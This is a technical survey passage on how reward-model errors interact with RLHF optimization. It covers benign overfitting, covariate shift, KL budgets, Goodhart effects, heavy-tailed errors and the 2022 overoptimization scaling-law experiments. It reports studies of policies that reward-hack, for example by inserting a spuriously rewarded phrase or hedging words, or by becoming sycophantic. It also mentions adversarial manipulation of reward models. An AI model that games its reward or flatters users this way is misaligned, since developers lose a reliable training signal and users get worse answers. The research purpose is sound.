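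A shared bias matters more once a policy optimizes the score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that weak optimization makes a policy agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with a false belief, and each of them scores 0.5 higher than any other answer. The optimal policy then agrees 41% of the time with β = 1 and 54% of the time with β = 0.5. If the reference policy almost never agrees, there is little to amplify. The 0.5 advantage doesn't come from memorized noise, so more labels from the same annotators would only make its estimate more precise, not remove it.

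Replacing the annotators with an AI doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviors and learns a weight for each from comparisons. The labels came from Google's Gemma model, which followed a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still learned a positive weight for sycophancy. The researchers then required the weights on undesirable behaviors to be zero or less, which made the scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. They judged for themselves which behaviors were undesirable rather than inferring this from the comparisons.

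## What optimization does to the fitted noise

The theorems on benign overfitting assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but a policy trained to raise the reward model's score changes that distribution. This is a covariate shift if the true scoring rule stays the same.

Setting shared biases aside makes it easier to see how much harm memorized errors can do after such a shift. Suppose again that annotators report numbers with random errors that average zero, and that the reward model fits every report with the smallest possible weights.

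### When new answers vary more than the training data

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extended the original bound on fitted noise to this case. Let s_i be the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and t_i the variance of the new inputs along the same direction. If the head has k directions, fitting the noise adds an error of about

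noise variance × [(1/n) × (t_1/s_1 + ... + t_k/s_k) + n × (t_{k+1}s_{k+1} + t_{k+2}s_{k+2} + ...) / (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + ...)²]

up to a constant factor. When the variances don't change, this is the familiar k/n + n/R_k.

In the regression example with 1,000 labels and a million tail directions, the noise term was 0.01 from the head plus 0.001 from the tail. If a policy's answers have 1,000 times as much variance in every tail direction, the tail's part rises to 1 and the total to about 1.01. The memorized noise then adds about as much error as the noise in a fresh label, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

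A 1,000-fold increase in the head variances would raise the noise term even further, to about 10. But true quality depends on the head features in this example, so it would also vary 1,000 times as much, and the error would be no larger relative to differences in true quality. A shift in the tail, by contrast, increases the error without increasing the variation in true quality.

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that extra tail directions make a perfect fit more robust to shifts in the tail, but not to shifts in the head. With 5,000 tail directions instead of a million, a fivefold increase in tail variance is enough to bring the tail's part to 1.

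They call a shift beneficial if it lowers the excess error and malignant if it raises it. The same shift can be either, depending on the number of tail directions. Suppose the head variances double and the tail variances fall by a factor of ten. With a million tail directions, most of the error comes from the head, so the noise term rises from 0.011 to 0.020. With 5,000, most of it comes from the tail, so the noise term falls from 0.21 to 0.04.

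Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two classes tested these predictions. Blurring the test images reduced the variance in the tail and made linear classifiers that fit every training label more accurate. Adding random pixel noise increased the tail variance and made the classifiers less accurate. Some images received both treatments, which lowered the variance in the head and raised it in the tail. This improved accuracy when the tail was large enough to suppress the noise and reduced accuracy otherwise. Photographs violate several of the theorem's assumptions, so these results are good evidence that the pattern extends beyond idealized data.

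Neural networks matched the theory less consistently. On artificial data, three-layer networks behaved like the linear model when the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than that, every tested shift raised the error, including shifts that should be beneficial under the theory. The width of the network made no difference. A reward model may therefore not respond to a shift as the linear theory predicts, even if it has billions of weights.

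Mallinar and colleagues assume that the training data and the new inputs have the same uncorrelated directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, removed this assumption and found that only the overall size of the new inputs' tail matters, so that tail doesn't need a high effective rank. In the example, the expected noise term would be 1.01 whether the new answers' total tail variance of 10,000 was spread over a million directions or concentrated in one. The training data still need the large, even tail.

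A shift can also expose what the reward model failed to learn. The model in the example barely learns tail features, which few training pairs differ in. If true quality depends on one of these features with a weight of 1, failing to learn it adds only 0.00001 to the average squared error before the shift, but about 1 once the policy varies that feature as much as a head feature.

Tang and colleagues show that a large shift in the tail can also slow learning. In one of their examples, the new inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and no ridge penalty makes the error fall faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which estimates the head directions and fits only those, achieves a rate of 1/n if the signal lies in the head. In the running example, it would keep the noise term near 0.01 for any moderate increase in tail variance. However, it does this by leaving most of the noise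 unfitted, so it does not interpolate the data, and it ignores any real quality in the tail.

### When the shift follows the fitted weights

These bounds average over the annotators' errors while the new distribution stays fixed. That makes sense for blurred photographs, because blurring doesn't depend on which labels were wrong. But training a policy on the score can cause a shift that depends on the errors. The errors affect the reward model's weights, the weights determine the scores, and training moves the policy toward answers with high scores.

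In the running example, the fitted noise has a length of about 10 as a weight vector. (The training inputs are differences between two answers. For simplicity, suppose that single answers vary by the same amounts.) A typical answer has a tail part of length 3.16, the square root of 10, which is almost perpendicular to the fitted noise. The noise therefore changes its score by only about 0.03. If the tail part had the same length but pointed along the fitted noise, it would earn

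10 × 3.16 = 31.6

in false reward. This is a thousand times the typical amount and almost 32 times the standard deviation of true quality, which is 1 in this example.

An answer that exploits the fitted noise would not look like a copy of any training example, so a filter that searches for near-duplicates of the training data would miss it. The fitted noise is a sum of the tail parts of a thousand training examples, each multiplied by the annotator's error on that example, and its cosine with any one tail part is typically about 0.03.

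The covariate-shift bound would not reflect it either. If every new answer had a tail component of length 3.16 along the fitted noise, the total tail variance would still be 10 and the tail would still contribute 0.001 to the bound, but the actual squared error would be about 1,000, a million times as much.

Hao and Zhang (2024) proved a general version of this result in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They let an adversary move each input a small distance in whatever direction increases the error most. In a linear model, a move of length α can change the prediction by up to α times the length of the weight vector. They showed that when overfitting is benign and the labels are noisy enough, the squared length of this vector grows without limit as data accumulate. The ordinary error goes to zero, but the error under attack, divided by α², goes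 to infinity. Without label noise, the weight vector of a perfect fit is at most as long as the true one, so the vulnerability comes from the fitted noise.

They also show that a ridge penalty doesn't always help. If the eigenvalues and the true weights both fall slowly enough, any penalty leaves either a growing vulnerability or an ordinary error far above that of the unpenalized fit. The running example is easier because the whole signal lies in ten strong directions. Adding a penalty of 90 to its built-in penalty of 10 reduces the length of the fitted noise from 10 to 1, while the excess error rises only from 0.011 to about 0.017. But the model then fits only about a tenth of each annotator's error, so it no longer interpolates.

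*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) gives a more encouraging result for classifiers trained on inputs that an adversary has perturbed. If the perturbations are moderate, the classifier can fit noisy labels and still get close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because Chen, Cao and Gu assume little label noise. The choice of metric probably matters too, because a classifier's error rate counts only wrong signs, while a policy gains from any increase in the score.

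### What a KL budget allows

An adversary who could edit the features directly would find the fitted noise immediately. A policy can only change how likely each answer is, and KL regularization limits how far it can move from the reference policy. Its possible shifts are also less varied than an adversary's. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that the distributions that matter in KL-regularized training form a one-dimensional path, along which the reward gradually reweights the reference policy's answers.

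This path is easy to calculate if the features of the reference policy's answers are Gaussian and the score is linear. Reweighting by exp(score/β) then moves the average of each feature but leaves the spread unchanged. Along each direction,

shift = variance × weight / β

and the KL cost is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations.

Multiplying by the variance protects the policy from the fitted noise. In the example, a typical head feature has a weight of about 0.3 and a variance of 1, while a typical tail feature has a weight of about 0.01 and a variance of 0.00001. The policy therefore shifts the head feature about three million times as far. The tail weights have a large norm only when taken together, and the policy can gain little from any one of them without incurring a large penalty.

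Adding up the costs over all directions and setting the total equal to a KL budget of K nats gives

proxy gain = √(2K) × standard deviation of proxy reward

gold gain = √(2K) × standard deviation of gold reward × correlation

where the standard deviations and the correlation between the two rewards are those among the reference policy's answers.

With K = 10, a policy trained on the true reward would gain 4.47. In the example with a million tail directions, the fitted noise adds 0.011 to the proxy's variance of about 1, so the correlation is 1/√1.011, or 0.995. The policy gains 4.45 in gold reward and 4.50 in proxy reward, so only 0.05 of the apparent improvement is false. With 5,000 tail directions, the noise adds 0.21 to the variance and the correlation falls to 0.91. The policy then gains 4.07 in gold reward and 4.92 in proxy reward, so 0.85 of the apparent improvement is false.

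In this model, overfitting that is benign for prediction is also nearly harmless for optimization. Even with the less favorable tail, optimization loses only about 9% of the possible gain.

To reach the false reward of 31.6, the policy would have to shift its answers by 3.16 in a direction where their standard deviation is only 0.00316. That is a shift of 1,000 standard deviations, which requires a KL divergence of half of 1,000², or 500,000 nats. Best-of-n with n = 60,000 uses only about 10 nats. Even with 500,000 nats, optimizing the proxy would move the policy along the head features instead, because that would raise the proxy reward by about 1,005, nearly all of it real.

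The square-root formula also sets a limit for policies that are not on this path. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than √(2K) × σ in reward if the reward's distribution under the reference policy has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the limit includes an extra term proportional to K, which allows larger gains, though these may not reflect real improvement when the reward is a proxy.

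*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes best-of-n with a linear reward model that is exactly right in a few directions and wrong only in directions that don't affect the true reward. If the features are Gaussian and independent, these errors reduce the gain in true reward but can't reverse it, however large they are. When they account for 99% of the proxy's variance, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is still 0.1, and with K = 10 the true reward rises by 0.45.

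*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reaches the same conclusion by looking at individual scores. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, an answer that scores x above average is better than average by

x × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

on average. In the example with 5,000 tail directions, an answer with a score of 5 has an expected true quality of 4.1. This shortfall is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper calls this form regressional, because high scores partly reflect lucky errors. The expected quality still rises with the score, so best-of-n with a larger n continues to find better answers.

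The gain can level off, however, if the reward model can't generalize. Aouad and colleagues consider a model in which every response has its own independent Gaussian quality, so comparisons of some responses provide no information about the others. With M comparisons, the data cover at most 2M responses, and a policy can do no better than choose the best of those that fit the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses fit, the gold gain is at most

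σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is now the standard deviation of gold reward. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit stops rising at 7.6 nats and never exceeds 3.9σ. The limit is the same whether the labels are perfect or follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The linear reward model in the running example gained 4.45 from 1,000 labels because its ten head weights also apply to responses no annotator has seen. Its labels were numbers, which carry more information than choices, but the main difference is that the responses share features. Without shared features, more optimization eventually stops helping, though it doesn't necessarily do harm.

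### What it takes for true quality to fall

In the linear Gaussian model, the correlation between proxy and gold reward stays the same however far the policy moves. Gold reward therefore keeps rising if the correlation is positive and falls from the start if it is negative. Measured gold rewards often rise first and then fall, so something outside this model must cause the reversal.

Mroueh explains the fall by assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy moves away from the reference. The resulting upper bound on the gold gain is a square-root term minus a term proportional to KL divergence, so it eventually falls. In the Gaussian model, the overestimate also grows, but only in proportion to √K, as the gain does, so it never overtakes the gain. Mroueh shows how fast the overestimate must grow to produce the fall, but not why it would grow that fast.

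One possible reason gold rewards fall during optimization is that true quality is not linear in the features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The paper calls this extremal Goodhart and describes it as the probable main cause of the falling gold rewards in its experiments.

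A small amount of curvature is enough. Suppose one Gaussian feature z, with variance 1, determines true quality:

quality = z - 0.1z²

A linear reward model trained on plenty of typical answers would learn the score z and leave only 2% of the variance in quality unexplained. Optimization with K nats raises the average of z by √(2K), so the change in gold reward is

√(2K) - 0.2K

This peaks at 2.5 when K = 12.5 and becomes negative when K exceeds 50. The fitted noise with 5,000 tail directions added an error ten times as large (21% of the variance in quality) but never caused a fall. The size of the average error is therefore a poor predictor of what optimization will do.

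Another possible reason is that text features are often rare rather than Gaussian. A phrase can be absent from nearly every answer but change the feature vector considerably when it appears. Suppose one in 2,000 answers has such a phrase, it appears in one training pair, and it makes up most of that pair's tail part. If the annotator overrated the answer with the phrase by 3, the model fits most of this error by giving the phrase a bonus of about 2.7. This barely affects the average error because the phrase is so rare.

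Always using the phrase would require only log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of KL divergence, compared with 500,000 nats for the aligned Gaussian direction. With a budget of 10 nats, the optimal policy in the running example would use the phrase in about 73% of its answers. Its gold gain would be about 3.2 instead of 4.45, because using the phrase takes up half the budget. This is reward hacking caused by a single memorized error, even though the errors average zero. If the phrase is harmless, gold reward still rises with K, but more slowly.

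For gold reward to fall, the answers with false reward must also be worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third output has the lowest quality, but a spurious feature gives it the highest proxy score. The reference policy rarely produces this output, so the proxy's correlation with true quality on that policy's outputs is still high, at 0.88.

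In the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, as the penalty weakens, the policy at first mostly replaces the second output with the first, and average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. The policy then shifts to the third output, although its score is only 0.02 higher than the first's. At 3.9 nats, the policy produces only the third output, and average quality is 0.4. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, a correlation of 0.88 would have given 88% of the possible gain at any KL divergence.

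The error in this example could come from a shared bias, missing data or one annotator's mistake. A random mistake would cause it only if it happened to fall on a rare and harmful feature. This is more likely when the data contain many features that each appear only once or twice, as in the three-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, where the policy's final choice depended on a single comparison.

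Extreme errors can also be more common than a Gaussian distribution would allow, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) did not find such heavy tails in the reward models it examined. It also proved that light-tailed errors don't cause overoptimization if they are independent of true quality. It suggests that the measured falls in gold reward occur because the errors are not independent, since the features that earn false reward may also make answers worse. It proposes looking for reward models whose errors lie in directions unrelated to human preferences. Random label noise spread thinly over a large tail comes close to this, so it is a less likely cause of falling gold reward than a systematic mistake about what makes an answer good.

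## Reward errors that held-out accuracy does not reveal

Held-out accuracy weights every misordered pair equally, but a policy that maximizes a score ends up with the highest-scoring answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how much this matters. They rank the reference policy's answers by true quality, from 0 to 1, and consider reward models that assign the same set of scores but give some of them to the wrong answers. For a given β, the optimal policy has the same KL divergence whichever answers the reward model misjudges, but its true quality depends on which ones they are, because the policy weights each answer by exp(score/β).

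Their formula makes it possible to compare two reward models with equal accuracy. Suppose one puts the best 30% of answers in reverse order and ranks all the others correctly, while another reverses only the worst 30%. Each misorders 9% of random pairs, so both have an accuracy of 91%. The policies trained on them beat a random answer from the reference policy at these rates:

| KL divergence | Best 30% reversed | Worst 30% reversed |
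|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 nats | 78% | 90% |
| 2.9 nats | 72% | 98% |
| No limit | 70% | 100% |

Errors among the best answers make true quality rise and then fall during optimization, while errors among the worst do almost no harm, and held-out accuracy does not distinguish the two. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how extreme a reward model's rare errors are, whether it gives equally good answers different scores, and how far apart it scores the answers a policy usually gives.

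### Rare errors of extreme size

The Gaussian calculation in the previous section assumed that extreme errors are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption matters a great deal. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

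If the proxy reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits how much that reward can rise. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper bound, quality grows without limit as β goes to zero. The policy weights each answer by exp(score/β), which equals exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). Because the two factors are independent, the second doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The policy's answers are then as good as if developers had trained it on the true reward with the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

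With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but are no better than it. In the proof, such a policy raises the total probability of answers whose errors exceed a threshold t to c/t, and lowers all other probabilities in proportion. The answers above the threshold add at least c to the average error, and the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

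For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 15 in false reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. If 0.01% of its answers instead have errors above 100,000, the gain is the same but the KL divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, this gain would require a KL divergence of 150 nats.

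Selecting answers by score has a similar problem. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of quality, and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of answers above a threshold returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. If quality in the example follows a standard Gaussian, answers that score above 5 are 0.77 better than average, but those above 20 are only 0.15 better. Those above 100 are only 0.03 better, because a score that high almost always comes from a huge error.

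An accuracy test would miss this, since errors above 1,000 affect about two in a billion comparisons. A guarantee of benign overfitting would not rule it out either. If every error shrank by a factor of 1,000, the average squared error would fall by a factor of a million, but the errors would still be heavy-tailed and the same theorem would apply.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper proves, for a simple class of policies, that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training over a fixed period, even with exact gradients. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

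Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail falls. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

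Random sampling rarely produces texts with extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring texts by changing one token at a time. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of only about e^(-1340). A policy that used this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13 nats.

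More recent evidence also points to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tail of reward scores is close to Gaussian across prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and tails are hard to measure. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable. In Zhou's tests on toxicity scores, a pilot with 2,000 prompts showed a large difference in tail shape between two conditions, but the difference nearly vanished with 30,000 prompts. Apparent heavy tails also disappeared once Zhou corrected for the scores' upper limit of 1.

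The independence assumption is probably the weaker one. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but optimization still stops improving quality. In their example, quality is standard Gaussian. Answers within 1 of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly right. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 is then a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the average quality of the top scorers never gets much above 1. One commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post behind the paper, argued that without independence the result could be catastrophic, harmless or even better than expected.

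Replacing KL divergence with a stricter measure would help against heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. One version takes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averages these ratios over the new policy's answers, and takes the logarithm of the average. In the example with a threshold, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the KL divergence 60 times smaller but raises this divergence from 11.5 to 16.1 nats. They prove that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite.

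### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into discriminative ability and specificity. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get scores that are equal or within some tolerance. Most benchmarks contain few pairs of equally good answers, so they mainly measure discriminative ability.

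A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and almost no specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each worth s points of reward, and every score also contains an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between -s/2 and s/2. Two such errors differ by less than s, so they can never reverse a pair of unequal answers. But two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score. If differences smaller than a fraction ε of a step count as ties, then for answers one step apart

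discriminative ability = 1 - ε²/2

and for equally good answers

specificity = ε(2 - ε)

With ε = 0.1, these are 99.5% and 19%. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 78% and 89%, so no tolerance makes both perfect, but rounding every score to the nearest step does.

Real reward models can give equally correct answers very different scores. On the question about Wimbledon 2019, the model that gave Novak Djokovic -1.3 and Juan Sebastián Cabal -15.4 gave -19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the doubles title with Cabal. It gave -18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win a title. The gap between Djokovic and Cabal, who are both correct answers, is therefore about four times the gap between Cabal and Sock, who is an incorrect one. On the part of RewardBench 2 that has several right answers per prompt, the same model had a discriminative ability of 99% but a specificity of only 42%.

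Reinforcement learning can train a language model to keep producing the answers that these false gaps favor. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When all the answers are equally good, only the false gaps remain, and the division scales them up to the size that real differences in quality would have.

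A bound on average error limits the size of such differences but not their direction. Suppose quality and style are independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the reward model gives quality a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.1. The false preference for style adds 0.01 to the average squared error, slightly less than fitting the noise did in the benign regression example. While quality can still improve, a policy with a budget of 10 nats shifts its style by 0.45 standard deviations. Once quality can no longer improve, the whole budget goes to style, which shifts by 4.5 standard deviations. If the same budget were spread evenly over errors in a million tail directions, each feature would shift by only about 0.004, too little to form a recognizable habit.

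As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues group answers with similar scores, without retraining the reward model. They score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units (dropout), and use the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. They calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a set amount. Answers go into the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in it. They order the clusters by average score and give each a whole number as its reward. The procedure makes training about 15% slower.

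Clustering usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. For a reward model called GRM, it raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. It would probably not help with the Wimbledon question, because the team counts gaps of less than 10 as small for that reward model, so Cabal and Farah would share a cluster with the two wrong answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering in their experiment with a spurious style reward. In one version, 80% of the reward model's training pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With raw scores, the policy got better at following instructions before hedging came to dominate its responses. When asked a riddle, it eventually put "possibly" in sentence after sentence. With clustered scores, it hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow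 instructions. Clipping extreme scores instead worked when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models, two KL penalties and three random seeds, and tested it on two sets of math problems and one of instructions. Clustering helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, a failed run lowered the average math score from 51.6 to 33.4 and made the spread too wide for the drop to count as a clear difference. Some of the gains came from limiting damage done by the training. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, the math score was 39.5 with raw rewards and 45.9 with clustered ones, but the model had scored 47.2 before any of this training. The results are stronger evidence that clustering protects against bad rewards than that it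 improves policies trained on good ones.

Ties can also be harmful. *Chasing the Tail* studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that another language model checks. An excellent answer and a merely good one may meet the same criteria and tie. When the team refined the rubrics to distinguish among a varied set of very good answers, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 31% to 40% on general prompts and from 22% to 34% on medical ones. *IdeaReward* (2026) studies reward models that compare research ideas. It counts ties as a defect and finds that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often tie on more than 40% of pairs. Whether it helps to give two answers the same score depends on whether they really differ in quality, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

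### Correct scores that barely differ

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among a policy's own answers to a prompt. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

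(average reward variance)^(-1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time is ten times as long. This is because policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, changes an answer's probability according to how far its score lies from the policy's average. When all the likely answers score about the same, each update is tiny. *MMR1* (2025) proves the complementary result that, in a basic version of this training, the expected improvement in the score is at least proportional to the score's variance.

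Razin and colleagues show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model leads to arbitrarily slow improvement. They also construct a reward model that misorders almost every pair of answers but improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer much higher than everything else. Low variance in the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order.

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, rescaled to a common range. They used the scores of an existing reward model as the true quality. To make a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance, they squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. The ordinary models correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers,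 yet true quality rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate model.

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at -0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. With longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. Training with the more accurate models also usually reached a given true quality with less KL divergence.

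Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance in reward matters more than its amount, because reward differences between good and bad answers help a policy learn, while differences between equally good answers mislead it. In their model with whole steps of quality, each of size s, suppose half of a policy's answers are right and half are one step worse. The true difference contributes 0.25s² to the variance and the errors contribute 0.083s², so errors account for a quarter of the total. Once 99% of the policy's answers are right, errors account for 89%. A reward model that was useful early in training can therefore become misleading later, even if its scores do not change.

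Even accurate reward differences can slow a policy's learning. Policy-gradient training most strongly reinforces answers that are already likely, so a policy can learn to favor a common mediocre answer over a rare excellent one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of -1. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyze, the initial push toward the mediocre answer is 89 times as strong as the push toward the best one. They prove that the policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving that answer a low score avoids the delay, so this error is beneficial.

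Benign-overfitting theory provides little information about reward variance. The theorems for classifiers bound the share of new pairs that a reward model misorders, and squeezing its scores together leaves that share unchanged. In regression, a small average error keeps the variance of the scores close to that of true quality. But true quality may vary too little among a policy's usual answers for the policy to improve quickly. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the true scores had a variance of only 0.26, and for the first few passes the policy improved faster with one of the flawed reward models than with the true scores.

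Shang and colleagues tried to build a better test from these ideas. Their version of accuracy ignores a misordered pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make such an answer more common. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in true quality, which they again measured with another reward model. The new test usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

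## Measured overoptimization compared with the theory's predictions

Accuracy tests are poor predictors of training results, so the best check is to optimize against a reward model and measure true quality during training. Using human judges is expensive because reliable estimates require many labels at every stage. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. The large model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the answers of policies optimized against those smaller models.

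### The 2022 experiments

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

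With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

d(a - b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(a - b × log d)

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n formula puts the peak at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. With reinforcement learning the decline is more gradual, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

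In the linear Gaussian model, gold reward grows in proportion to d, so b is zero. A nonzero b requires another cause, such as curvature. In the earlier example, where quality was z - 0.1z², the gain was √(2K) - 0.2K, or d(1.41 - 0.2d), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

The OpenAI team interprets the constants in a similar way. In their account, regressional Goodhart, the selection of lucky errors, makes *a* smaller than the slope of the proxy reward. They attribute most of *b* to extremal Goodhart, in which learned patterns fail on unusual answers. They expect causal Goodhart, in which a feature accompanies quality without producing it, to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. Length is such a feature if informative answers merely tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They consider their policies too weak for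 that and warn that the formulas may break down for stronger ones.

With 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies led to higher peaks in gold reward. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit every proxy, and *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The effect of data size followed no such clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization.

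The team also trained proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons. The gold reward was the same as after one pass, as expected under benign overfitting, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. But this was a weak test of whether repetition does harm, because the proxies had learned very little that overfitting could damage. Their held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

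A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for the two methods. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward looked more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

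The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt vary erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", while best-of-100 returned a muddled description of a tornado. The tornado description had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (-0.34 versus 0.48).

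### The same pattern without a separate reward model

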